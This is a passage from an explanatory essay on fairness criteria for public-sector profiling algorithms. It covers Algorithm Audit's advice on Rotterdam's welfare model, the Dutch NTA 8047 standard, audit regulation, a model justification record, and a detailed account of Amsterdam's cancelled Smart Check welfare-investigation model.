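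Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, show that legal expertise alone can't settle which characteristics a model should use. Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, act without bias and prepare decisions carefully, which includes choosing a suitable method. Rotterdam once used a model with more than 60 characteristics to select welfare recipients for investigation. The principle of care doesn't determine whether the number of children, or an official's rating of someone's assertiveness, was a suitable characteristic. Every characteristic correlates to some degree with a protected one, and a statistician can rank them by the strength of that correlation, but someone still has to decide how strong a correlation is acceptable. Courts could decide, but few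 such cases reach them. Meuwese and colleagues expect the technical standards under the EU AI Act to leave the question open too, because the standards will cover mostly technical matters and will address fundamental rights only through procedures.

Geography provides a simpler example. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, accept that an insurer may charge more for flood cover in a rainy area than in a desert, but they object to a lender lowering people's credit scores because they live in a poor neighborhood. Both practices produce regional patterns in outcomes, and data alone, however much is collected, can't show which pattern is legitimate.

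Experts often go further and recommend a metric. *How to Choose a Fairness Measure*, by Picogna, de Swart and colleagues, offers auditors a workflow for selecting one. Such help is useful, but choosing a metric means deciding whose complaint counts most, and an auditor who chooses alone makes that decision for everyone else.

### A commission's advice on Rotterdam

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit foundation, convenes a commission of experts and other interested parties to judge each case, then publishes the commission's advice for others to reuse or challenge. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt from Algorithm Audit*, the foundation's board members explain that they don't certify algorithms, because nobody has established criteria for calling one acceptable. The foundation calls its collection of advice "algoprudence", by analogy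 with jurisprudence, although the advice binds nobody. For each case, staff describe the algorithm, its legal setting and the open questions in a problem statement, and the commission gives its advice in a separate document.

One early case concerned a Rotterdam model that selected welfare recipients for re-examination, a check on whether they were still entitled to benefits. In 2021 the city's court of audit warned that the model's use of low literacy as a characteristic could lead to indirect discrimination. Journalists at Argos and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's technical documentation through freedom of information requests and criticized its subjective characteristics and skewed training data. The Algorithm Register's entry *Re-examining benefit recipients* lists the model as out of use since early 2022, so Algorithm Audit's advice came too late for the people the model had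 selected. Algorithm Audit addressed the advice to all Dutch and European municipalities.

The foundation acted independently of Rotterdam. Its staff consulted welfare recipients, their advocates, journalists, lawyers, researchers and the city, then asked the commission which characteristics a municipality may use to select people for re-examination. The commission also had to compare profiles made by an algorithm with those made by experienced officials. Its five members were an ombudsman, a researcher at another ombudsman's office, an alderman from Tilburg and two university lecturers in law, technology and governance. They met in Rotterdam on June 30, 2023, and all approved the text on August 30. According to Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023), the Dutch digitalization minister received it on November 29.

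In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), the commission of El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues first considered the purpose of re-examination. If a city wants to help people correct mistakes, it may have good reason to look for those with low literacy, who are more likely to make mistakes on the forms. But the commission assumed that re-examination was closer to strict control, which people find intrusive and stressful. For that purpose it rejected low literacy as a selection criterion, because it correlates with ethnic origin. The same correlation exists when the purpose is to help, but being selected then has different consequences.

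Of the 17 characteristics the commission considered, it accepted six:

- age
- missed appointments with the city
- reminders to supply information
- participation in a program leading to work
- type of living arrangement
- a rule that reduces benefits for people who share housing costs

It rejected the other eleven for various reasons. Postcode and low literacy can both act as proxies for origin. Nobody can measure assertiveness objectively. Data on experience in a particular industry go out of date as the job market changes.

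The commission also rejected the type of model. Rotterdam had used xgboost, which combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees. In a letter explaining why someone had been selected, the city could say only how many trees had led to that result because of the person's age and how many because of their living arrangement. With a simpler method, the city could say that it had selected people between two given ages with a given living arrangement. The recipient could then check those facts and question whether they were good grounds for selection.

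The commission also wanted cities to check random samples, to prevent feedback loops. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have made a mistake, and officials check 900 people from one group and 100 from the other. They find 90 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. If the records count everyone they didn't check as correct, a model trained on those records will direct even more checks at the first group. Random checks would show that mistakes are equally common in both.

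Another city can apply this reasoning to its own model, and Meuwese and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that this already happens, though all three hold positions at Algorithm Audit. But the advice can't justify a fairness criterion, because the commission judged a model's inputs, not how often the model is wrong about each group, and set no tolerance. A model that used only the six accepted characteristics could still wrongly select one group far more often than another. Age is a particular concern because Rotterdam's training data were unrepresentative of young people. The commission required reliable historical data but left the details of data quality to existing guidelines, so a city that copied only the list of characteristics could repeat the problem.

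The advice also records no individual objections, so it shows little about where the members disagreed, though it states that particular statements may not reflect each member's views. No one joined the commission as a welfare recipient, although Algorithm Audit describes people subject to an algorithm as typical members. Staff had consulted recipients beforehand about their experience, but the recipients had no vote on the conclusions.

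### NTA 8047

Since mid-2026, Dutch public bodies have also had a general method for testing profiling algorithms, which they use to decide whom to check or support. NEN, the national standards institute, published it as NTA 8047, a Dutch Technical Agreement. Such agreements are voluntary and cover subjects that have no formal standard yet. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), by the research organization TNO, describes how 35 organizations, including the Tax Administration, the Interior Ministry, universities and civil-society groups, worked on the method for more than a year. TNO contributed technical expertise.

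The agreement is meant for algorithms that don't count as AI under the EU AI Act, such as simple rules for selecting files. These can discriminate without any machine learning. TNO gives the example of a rule that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers, although cash is more common in some cultures.

An organization works through the 65-page document much like a checklist. It covers four areas:

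1. Purpose and context: what the algorithm is for and where the organization will use it.
2. Data and assumptions: which data it uses, and whether any of them correlate directly with characteristics such as gender or background.
3. Testing and monitoring: how to measure bias and which results are acceptable.
4. Transparency and accountability: how to explain the algorithm and answer for its use.

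One minimum requirement concerns statistical parity. If 10% of the population has a migration background, about 10% of the people the algorithm selects should have one too. If the selection deviates significantly, the organization must either justify the deviation or revise its approach. An algorithm that departs from parity may therefore stay in use if there is a good explanation. Weerts notes that Dutch law similarly allows an objective justification for an indirect distinction.

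To use the signal, an organization has to decide what counts as a significant deviation. Suppose an algorithm selects 1,000 people, of whom 160 (16%) have a migration background. If the expected share is 10%, chance would rarely produce more than about 119, so the organization has to explain the deviation. If the algorithm selects only 50 people and 8 have a migration background, the share is again 16%, but chance alone would produce at least 8 about one time in eight.

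The choice of comparison group also matters. If the algorithm selects from people who receive a certain benefit, and 18% of them have a migration background, then a 16% share among those selected is slightly below parity. An organization should name the comparison group before it counts, because otherwise it can hide an awkward deviation by changing the group.

The signal requires no data on outcomes, so even a small municipality can use it. But it misses unfairness that leaves selection rates equal, such as careful selection in one group and random selection in another. The justification can also be weak, since an organization might justify a deviation by citing past investigations that found more mistakes in one group only because investigators checked that group more often. Results from a random sample would be better evidence.

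Cor Veenman, a TNO scientist, says the agreement "does not act as a referee" and that following it doesn't guarantee an algorithm free of discrimination. Organizations judge their own explanations unless they invite someone else to. The Interior Ministry plans pilots to see how the agreement works in practice and which public bodies need to use it, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026).

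### Reviews that approve without scrutiny

An outside fairness review can be uninformative if the reviewer checks only whether a model meets the criterion that the company chose. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a system complies with norms or laws. One of its examples is the outside assessments that privacy settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission often require, in which assessors check a company against its own goals instead of an independent standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it received several adverse court rulings, some suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

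Even an independent and critical reviewer may change little. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax. In their final report, published in July 2020, they called some of the company's decisions significant setbacks for civil rights. But Facebook had not committed to following their recommendations, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they called for.

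In 2022 the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, found that anyone could sell algorithm audits without proof of quality, except in highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. It also found that auditors often lacked the access they needed, and concluded that without agreed standards an audit can provide only advice, not assurance.

Independence therefore takes more than hiring an outsider. The reviewer should be free to question the criterion as well as the test, receive the same fee whatever the result, and publish the findings without the client's permission. The reviewer should also have access to individual records with outcomes, so that they can recalculate the error rates, and to earlier versions of the model, including those that failed. Someone with authority over the model should have to answer each finding by a set date. Extra approvals add little if every reviewer relies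 on the same figures from the developers, and the approvals Amsterdam obtained for its welfare model should be judged with this in mind.

Algorithm Audit's work on Rotterdam meets some of these conditions. It paid for the work with public and philanthropic grants, chose its own questions and published its answers. But it could examine the model in detail only because journalists had forced the city to release the documentation. The foundation discloses that the Interior Ministry is one of its funders. That funding would matter if the foundation reviewed one of the ministry's algorithms.

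### The justification record, field by field

A justification record states the chosen criterion, the reasons, the objections and the evidence. Even researchers who specialize in bias often leave out the reasons. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that the papers' motivations were often vague and lacked moral reasoning, and that the proposed measures matched those motivations poorly. The survey covers only one field, so it doesn't show how often studies in other fields justify their metrics.

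A useful record has seven fields.

**Decision and harms.** The organization describes what happens to a person after the model flags them, in words that person would recognize, and explains whom each kind of error harms and how. A description such as "supports efficient processing" omits both the consequences of a flag and the harms from errors.

The **criterion and tolerance** field gives the formula, the groups, the largest acceptable gap and the rule for passing the test. It also gives the moral reason for each choice, including why the acceptable gap isn't smaller.

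For each serious alternative, the organization explains the arguments for it and the reasons for rejecting it. The alternatives should include not using a model.

Readers need to know the names or roles of the people consulted, how the organization found them, whether it paid them, and what they had the power to decide. Without these details, readers could mistake attendance at one briefing for approval of the result.

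People who objected to the chosen fairness criteria should write or approve the summary of their objection, and the organization should reply to it. Objectors who depend on the organization for income or housing can remain anonymous.

**Test results.** The organization reports counts and intervals for each group, before and after any constraint, and includes failed tests.

**Triggers for revision.** This field lists the events that reopen the decision and names the person who must act on them.

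Suppose a city wants a model to select which rent support applications get an extra document check. During a six-month pilot, caseworkers check all 5,600 applications by hand without knowing which ones the model would flag. The developers have not used any of these applications to build the model.

| | Applicants born abroad | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Flagged, of correct applications | 180 of 1,500 (12.0%) | 315 of 3,000 (10.5%) |
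| Flagged, of incorrect applications | 300 of 500 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |

The city's record could then read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and harms | Flagged applicants must send extra documents and wait about three weeks longer for their first payment. Some will fall behind on rent. If the city misses a mistake, it may later demand money back. |
| Criterion and tolerance | Equal false positive rates for applicants born abroad and others, because people who applied correctly have the strongest complaint about a delay. The gap may be at most 4 percentage points, or 40 extra delays per 1,000 correct applications. The whole 95% interval must lie within this limit. We fixed these rules on March 2, before the pilot. |
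| Rejected alternatives | Statistical parity: we expect more mistakes in applications with foreign income documents. Equal true positive rates: missed mistakes matter too, but people can repay in installments. Random checks only: they would take far more work to find the same number of mistakes. |
| Who was consulted | Nine tenants, whom a tenants' association invited and the city paid. Four had experienced a delayed payment. The group could reject the model. A lawyer and a statistician advised it. |
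| Dissent | Two tenants wanted a limit of 2 points, because a late payment can lead to eviction. We replied that the pilot would probably be too small to confirm such a small gap. We will pay an advance to anyone who waits more than a week. |
| Test results | The gap is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.5. The model passes. It flags 24% of applicants born abroad and 19% of others. In the pilot, 25% and 17% of their applications were incorrect. We trained the model without a fairness constraint. |
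| Triggers for revision | We repeat the test every year and after any change to the model, the form or the rules. The head of benefits must suspend the model if it fails. Permission to use it ends after two years. |

Critics can use this record to raise specific objections, though it doesn't prove that the city chose well. The two tenants can point out that the city could have run a longer pilot instead of accepting a looser limit. Someone else might ask why the city doesn't explain foreign income documents better on the form, since a clearer explanation could reduce both the mistakes and the difference in checks. Both objections would be harder to make if the city had recorded only that the model passed a fairness test.

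### Declaring the criterion before seeing the results

The date in the second field matters because the same pilot supports several different conclusions:

| Metric | Born abroad | Others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| False positive share | 9.0% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| False positive rate | 12.0% | 10.5% | 1.5 |
| Share flagged | 24.0% | 18.8% | 5.3 |
| False discovery rate | 37.5% | 46.7% | 9.2 |

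If the city chose a criterion after seeing this table, it could pick equal true positive rates and announce a perfect result. An opponent could pick statistical parity and show that the model disadvantages people born abroad. Another critic could use the false discovery rates to argue that it disadvantages everyone else. Each could find a respectable moral argument for their choice, and readers could not tell whether the argument or the result came first.

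Jafta and colleagues make this order part of an audit protocol, published in November 2026, for decisions about people in different places:

1. The regulator, together with experts and affected people, declares which features make two people comparable, and gives a reason for each.
2. The regulator declares how much regional variation in outcomes a fair system may show.
3. The auditor models where members of the protected group live and how the features vary by location, without using the outcomes.
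4. The auditor estimates the disparity between comparable people, with its uncertainty.
5. The auditor compares this estimate with what a fair system would produce in the same population.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations from the first two steps.

The disparity measure counts pairs of comparable people in which the person from the area with more members of the protected group got the bad outcome and the other did not. Pairs count for more when the two areas differ more. Chance produces such pairs even in a fair system. If everyone has a 30% chance of refusal, each pair has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance of being counted. The auditor therefore has to simulate outcomes under the declared fair system and use those as the benchmark instead of zero.

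Jafta and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated cities. City A's system is fair and scores 0.0468, while City B's is unfair and scores 0.0405. A threshold of 0.0441, calibrated on other cities, would flag the fair system and pass the unfair one. The protocol correctly flags only City B's system, because just 8 of 499 simulations of a fair system there scored at least as high, compared with nearly a third in City A.

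The second declaration can reverse the verdict. If the regulator treated finer regional differences as legitimate, the benchmark for City B would rise and the system might pass. Anyone who made this choice after seeing the outcomes could adjust it to get the verdict they wanted. Jafta and colleagues therefore recommend recording the declarations in advance, for example in a time-stamped audit plan, much as medical researchers register clinical trials before they start. They also want auditors to report the verdict under slightly coarser and finer declarations, so that readers can see how much it depends on the choice.

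In simulations with legitimate regional clustering, an audit that ignored the clustering flagged 15.9% of fair systems. Audits using thresholds borrowed from other populations flagged up to 21.0%, while audits calibrated on their own populations flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. But in the main test the calibrated audit detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, so Jafta and colleagues say that passing the audit is weak evidence of fairness.

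This last point separates their verdict from the test in the rent-support record. Their protocol presumes that a system is fair until the data show otherwise, so a small sample protects the organization. The city has to show that the gap lies within its tolerance, which is harder to do with a small sample. An organization that wants to call its model fair should accept the city's burden of proof. Their objection to fixed thresholds doesn't rule out the city's 4-point limit, because it concerns a score that chance pushes above zero by a different amount in each place, while the city's limit is a judgment about how much extra delay is acceptable.

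An organization can change its criterion if it learns something new, but it should keep the old version in the record, explain the change and test the new criterion on new data. If it had already seen relevant results when it first chose a criterion, such as results from an earlier model, it should record that too.

### What laws and standards require

Existing rules cover parts of a written justification, but neither the EU AI Act nor New York City's law on hiring tools explicitly requires organizations to report dissent or explain why they rejected other fairness criteria.

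The AI Act classifies certain systems as high-risk, including some that assess creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must check their data for possible biases and work to prevent them. They must also prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV, which includes the main design choices and their rationale, any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements, the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and dated and signed test reports. Providers must also explain why their performance metrics suit the system. A provider could include most of a justification record under these headings, but could also name a metric and give a purely technical reason for it.

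Authorities can request this documentation, but the Act doesn't require providers to publish it, so affected people may never see the reasons. Public bodies and some private organizations that use high-risk systems must separately assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be harmed. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act's current text gives the date that applies to each provider.

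IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias from an international engineering association, is closer in form to the justification record. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile" of how they dealt with bias throughout the system's life, including whom the system affects, how well the data represent those people and which risks the developers found. An organization that already keeps a bias profile could add the moral reasons, the rejected criteria and the dissent.

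New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and more public. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5 of that year. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only disparate impact, by race and gender. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, between groups. The law sets no minimum ratio. The city chose this comparison for all employers, however they use the tool, and they need not explain why it suits their decision.

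Few employers published anything in the law's first months. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tool is covered, so outsiders can't tell whether the rest broke the law or were exempt.

Official enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. For 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The city promised improvements, and by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don’t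 Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more published ratios, but employers would still not have to give reasons for relying on them.

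## The case of Amsterdam's welfare-investigation model

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city took most of the steps experts recommend for building such a model responsibly. It chose a fairness criterion and explained why, tested for bias, consulted welfare recipients, hired outside reviewers and ran a pilot. It also gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from design to cancellation. The statistics come mostly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

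### Purpose and design

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. An investigation can delay payments that people urgently need. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. In those cases, he says, the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Until 2007, the city's welfare department visited every applicant at home.

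The city wanted Smart Check to take over from caseworkers the first selection of applications to investigate, flag fewer people and be right about more of them. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Staff would still make the decisions. According to *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, one enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it, and someone in the income department would decide on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

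The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application using 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications for benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what had raised a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

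The training data had two weaknesses. Staff had judged which past cases were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab pointed out that if caseworkers had been too suspicious of one ethnic group, the model could learn that bias. The past cases also didn't resemble ordinary applications. More than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

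### Why the city chose the false positive share

Officials wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly, so they aimed for equal false positive shares, meaning that the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of all applicants in each group. They considered the false discovery rate but rejected it because it concerns how efficient the flags are, not how the model affects vulnerable groups.

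This reasoning counts against the false discovery rate, but it doesn't favor the false positive share over the false positive rate, which measures how likely applicants who have made no mistake are to be flagged. The false positive share was easier to calculate, though, because the city had to check only flagged applications. For the false positive rate, the city also relied on caseworkers' judgment of the unflagged ones.

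### One model, several verdicts

Lighthouse published these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The base rates follow from these figures. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrongly flagged people, so dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of the group whose applications did not need investigation. The rest of the group is the base rate:

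Dutch: 1 − 13.70/25.86 = 47%

Non-Dutch: 1 − 17.68/43.88 = 60%

The model correctly flags 20.88% of all Dutch applicants (34.58 − 13.70) and 35.36% of all non-Dutch applicants. Dividing these figures by each group's base rate gives true positive rates of 44% and 59%.

A critic could point out that, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants at 1.7 times the rate of Dutch applicants. A defender could answer that flags against non-Dutch applicants were correct more often. On the city's own measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, the smallest of the three ratios that count against the model.

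The true positive rates can be read as favoring either group. The city said it wanted to protect people from debts that build up when it pays benefits by mistake. On that view, the model served Dutch applicants worse, because it missed 56% of their applications that needed investigation, compared with 41% for non-Dutch applicants. Someone who sees an investigation mainly as a burden would say the model favored Dutch applicants, because it spared a larger share of them an investigation that was needed.

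Meeting the city's criterion perfectly would not have given innocent applicants equal protection. If the developers had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. Even a lottery that picked 40% of each group at random would have failed the criterion. Everyone would have faced the same risk of investigation, but 21% of Dutch applicants and 16% of non-Dutch applicants would have been investigated needlessly, because a larger share of Dutch applications were in order.

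All these calculations depend on the labels. The base rates of 47% and 60% are similar to those in the training data but far too high for ordinary applications. They also measure how often staff considered an application worth investigating, which may differ from how often it contained a serious error. If staff were more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the true base rates could be closer together.

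### Improving several criteria at once

The impossibility results only rule out closing every gap at once. They do not support Lighthouse's claim that reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the shares flagged, or in both. Two hypothetical changes show that the first model was far from the limit those results set. In one, the model flags 40% of each group and 35% of its flags are wrong. In the other, staff ignore a randomly chosen quarter of the flags against non-Dutch applicants.

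| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Flag 40% of each group, 35% wrongly | Ignore a quarter of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 11.7 | 0 |

If the model flagged 40% of each group and 35% of those flags were wrong, three measures would be equal despite the different base rates: the share of applicants flagged, the share of flags that are wrong, and the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, which would be 14%. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model would still flag 26% of the Dutch and 35% of the non-Dutch, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants have nothing to investigate. The true positive rates would be 55% for Dutch applicants and 44% for non-Dutch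 applicants. All five gaps would be smaller than in the first model.

The city may not have been able to build such a model. The model would have needed better information to flag more Dutch applicants than before while being wrong about a smaller share of them. Ignoring flags at random requires no better information, and it narrows four gaps without widening the fifth, which disproves the claim that one gap must grow whenever another shrinks. It would still be a poor policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and misses errors that the model had found.

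Lighthouse found that when the city later changed the model, the gap in false discovery rates widened substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. These findings concern one method applied to one model, and another method might not have widened the gaps.

### Reweighting and the pilot

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. In May 2022 the results showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

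The city had tested its caseworkers in the same way, which organizations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that cases that had warranted investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. They did not try to correct the gap between men and women. In tests, the difference by nationality almost disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said of the result, "Because it was fair … we could continue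 the process."

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse dates this pilot to June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The disparities had now reversed:

| | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch | Dutch |
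| Gender more often wrongly flagged | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% | Women |

Lighthouse also found the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. A city spokesperson said the city's own bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

Lighthouse and the city disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations than before, and that its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The *Project overview* on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

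Comparing the model's decisions directly with caseworkers' could have resolved the disagreement, but it is unclear whether the city could do this. According to the joint investigation, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the old selection process, so the city had no caseworker decisions to use for comparison. Both accounts could be true if staff reviewed only the model's output. Either way, an inconclusive bias analysis cannot support a claim that the model met its fairness criterion.

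### Why the disparities reversed

The reweighted model gave different results in the tests and in the pilot. Overcorrecting for nationality cannot fully explain the difference, because the gender gap also reversed, and the developers had not tried to correct it. The published figures are consistent with at least four other explanations.

Chance may account for some of the change. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would still be 22%, but the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 points, just excluding zero. The relative difference alone doesn't show which situation the city was in.

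The applicants may also have changed, since more than a year passed between the last applications in the earlier test and the pilot. The developers had balanced the model on older cases, and that balance may have depended on who applied then.

The threshold was probably too low for ordinary applications. If 7% of applications needed investigation and the model kept the error rates it first had for Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag 31 of every 1,000 applications and wrongly flag 240. The pilot did better, since the model's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers'. But Lighthouse also concluded that the model flagged too many people, which the city could have fixed by raising the threshold. Changing the threshold can also change the gaps between groups, though Lighthouse considered the reversal harder to explain than why the model flagged too many people.

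Finally, the people who decided whether a flag was right may have been biased. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 flags in each group are wrong. If investigators uphold 10 of the wrong flags against non-Dutch applicants, the records will contain 50 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and only 40 for non-Dutch ones. The investigators' prejudice against non-Dutch applicants would then make the model look biased against Dutch ones. Such prejudice could also help explain why caseworkers and the model in the pilot seemed to disadvantage the same groups, though the figures don't confirm it.

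To tell these explanations apart, a city would need a larger pilot and a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications. Several people would have to judge each application without knowing the score or the applicant's nationality. Lighthouse can't do this with its own data, because privacy law allowed the city to share only totals for each group. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match its earlier bias report. Lighthouse found no sign of manipulation and considered the results substantively the same.

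### Approvals and objections

While it was building Smart Check, the city obtained approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. It also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. These reviews came before the pilot, so they could not show how the model would treat new applicants. Approval from a privacy body is also weak evidence that equal false positive shares are the right criterion.

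The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed the project. City employees first presented their plan to the council in the fall of 2021 and met with it twice more. The council's feedback, which openresearch.amsterdam describes as "valuable input" on the model's design and use, led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The council then stopped taking part.

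The council argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, so this figure understates what the city was looking for. But the council was questioning whether the benefits could justify the intrusion, which no fairness criterion can settle. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal, but even if true, this doesn't answer their argument.

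The city could still have gone ahead after publishing a reasoned reply and putting the disagreement to elected politicians. Instead, members of the city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work and in the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. Of the four conditions for a fair procedure, the city came closest to meeting the publicity condition, by registering the model and disclosing how it worked. Affected people could influence the design, but they had no power to stop the project.

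Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally for nearly two years when he first saw the plan in February 2023. He warned in a letter that reweighting by migration background could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for this could still leave the model unfair to migrant women in certain neighborhoods. He also doubted that a city has the right to use data on past behavior to judge what its citizens will do, an objection that no correction to the model could resolve.

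### Cancellation and the return to caseworkers

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say after the pilot that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later explained he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

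Amsterdam was right to stop the pilot, because it could not show that the model was fair and had no clear sign that applicants would benefit from a longer trial. The city learned this after 1,600 applications, whereas other Dutch agencies have used disputed models for years. However, its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still presents more equal treatment and fewer needless investigations as its advantages.

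Caseworkers went back to selecting applications for investigation, although the city had tested them and found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision", because the objections to the model also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, and points out that nobody tried systematically to correct the caseworkers' bias.

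Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council always said so, but she never saw this as a reason to automate it. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs, the demand that recipients document every change in their lives, and the distrust they face. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials could use a model to "hide themselves behind digital walls".

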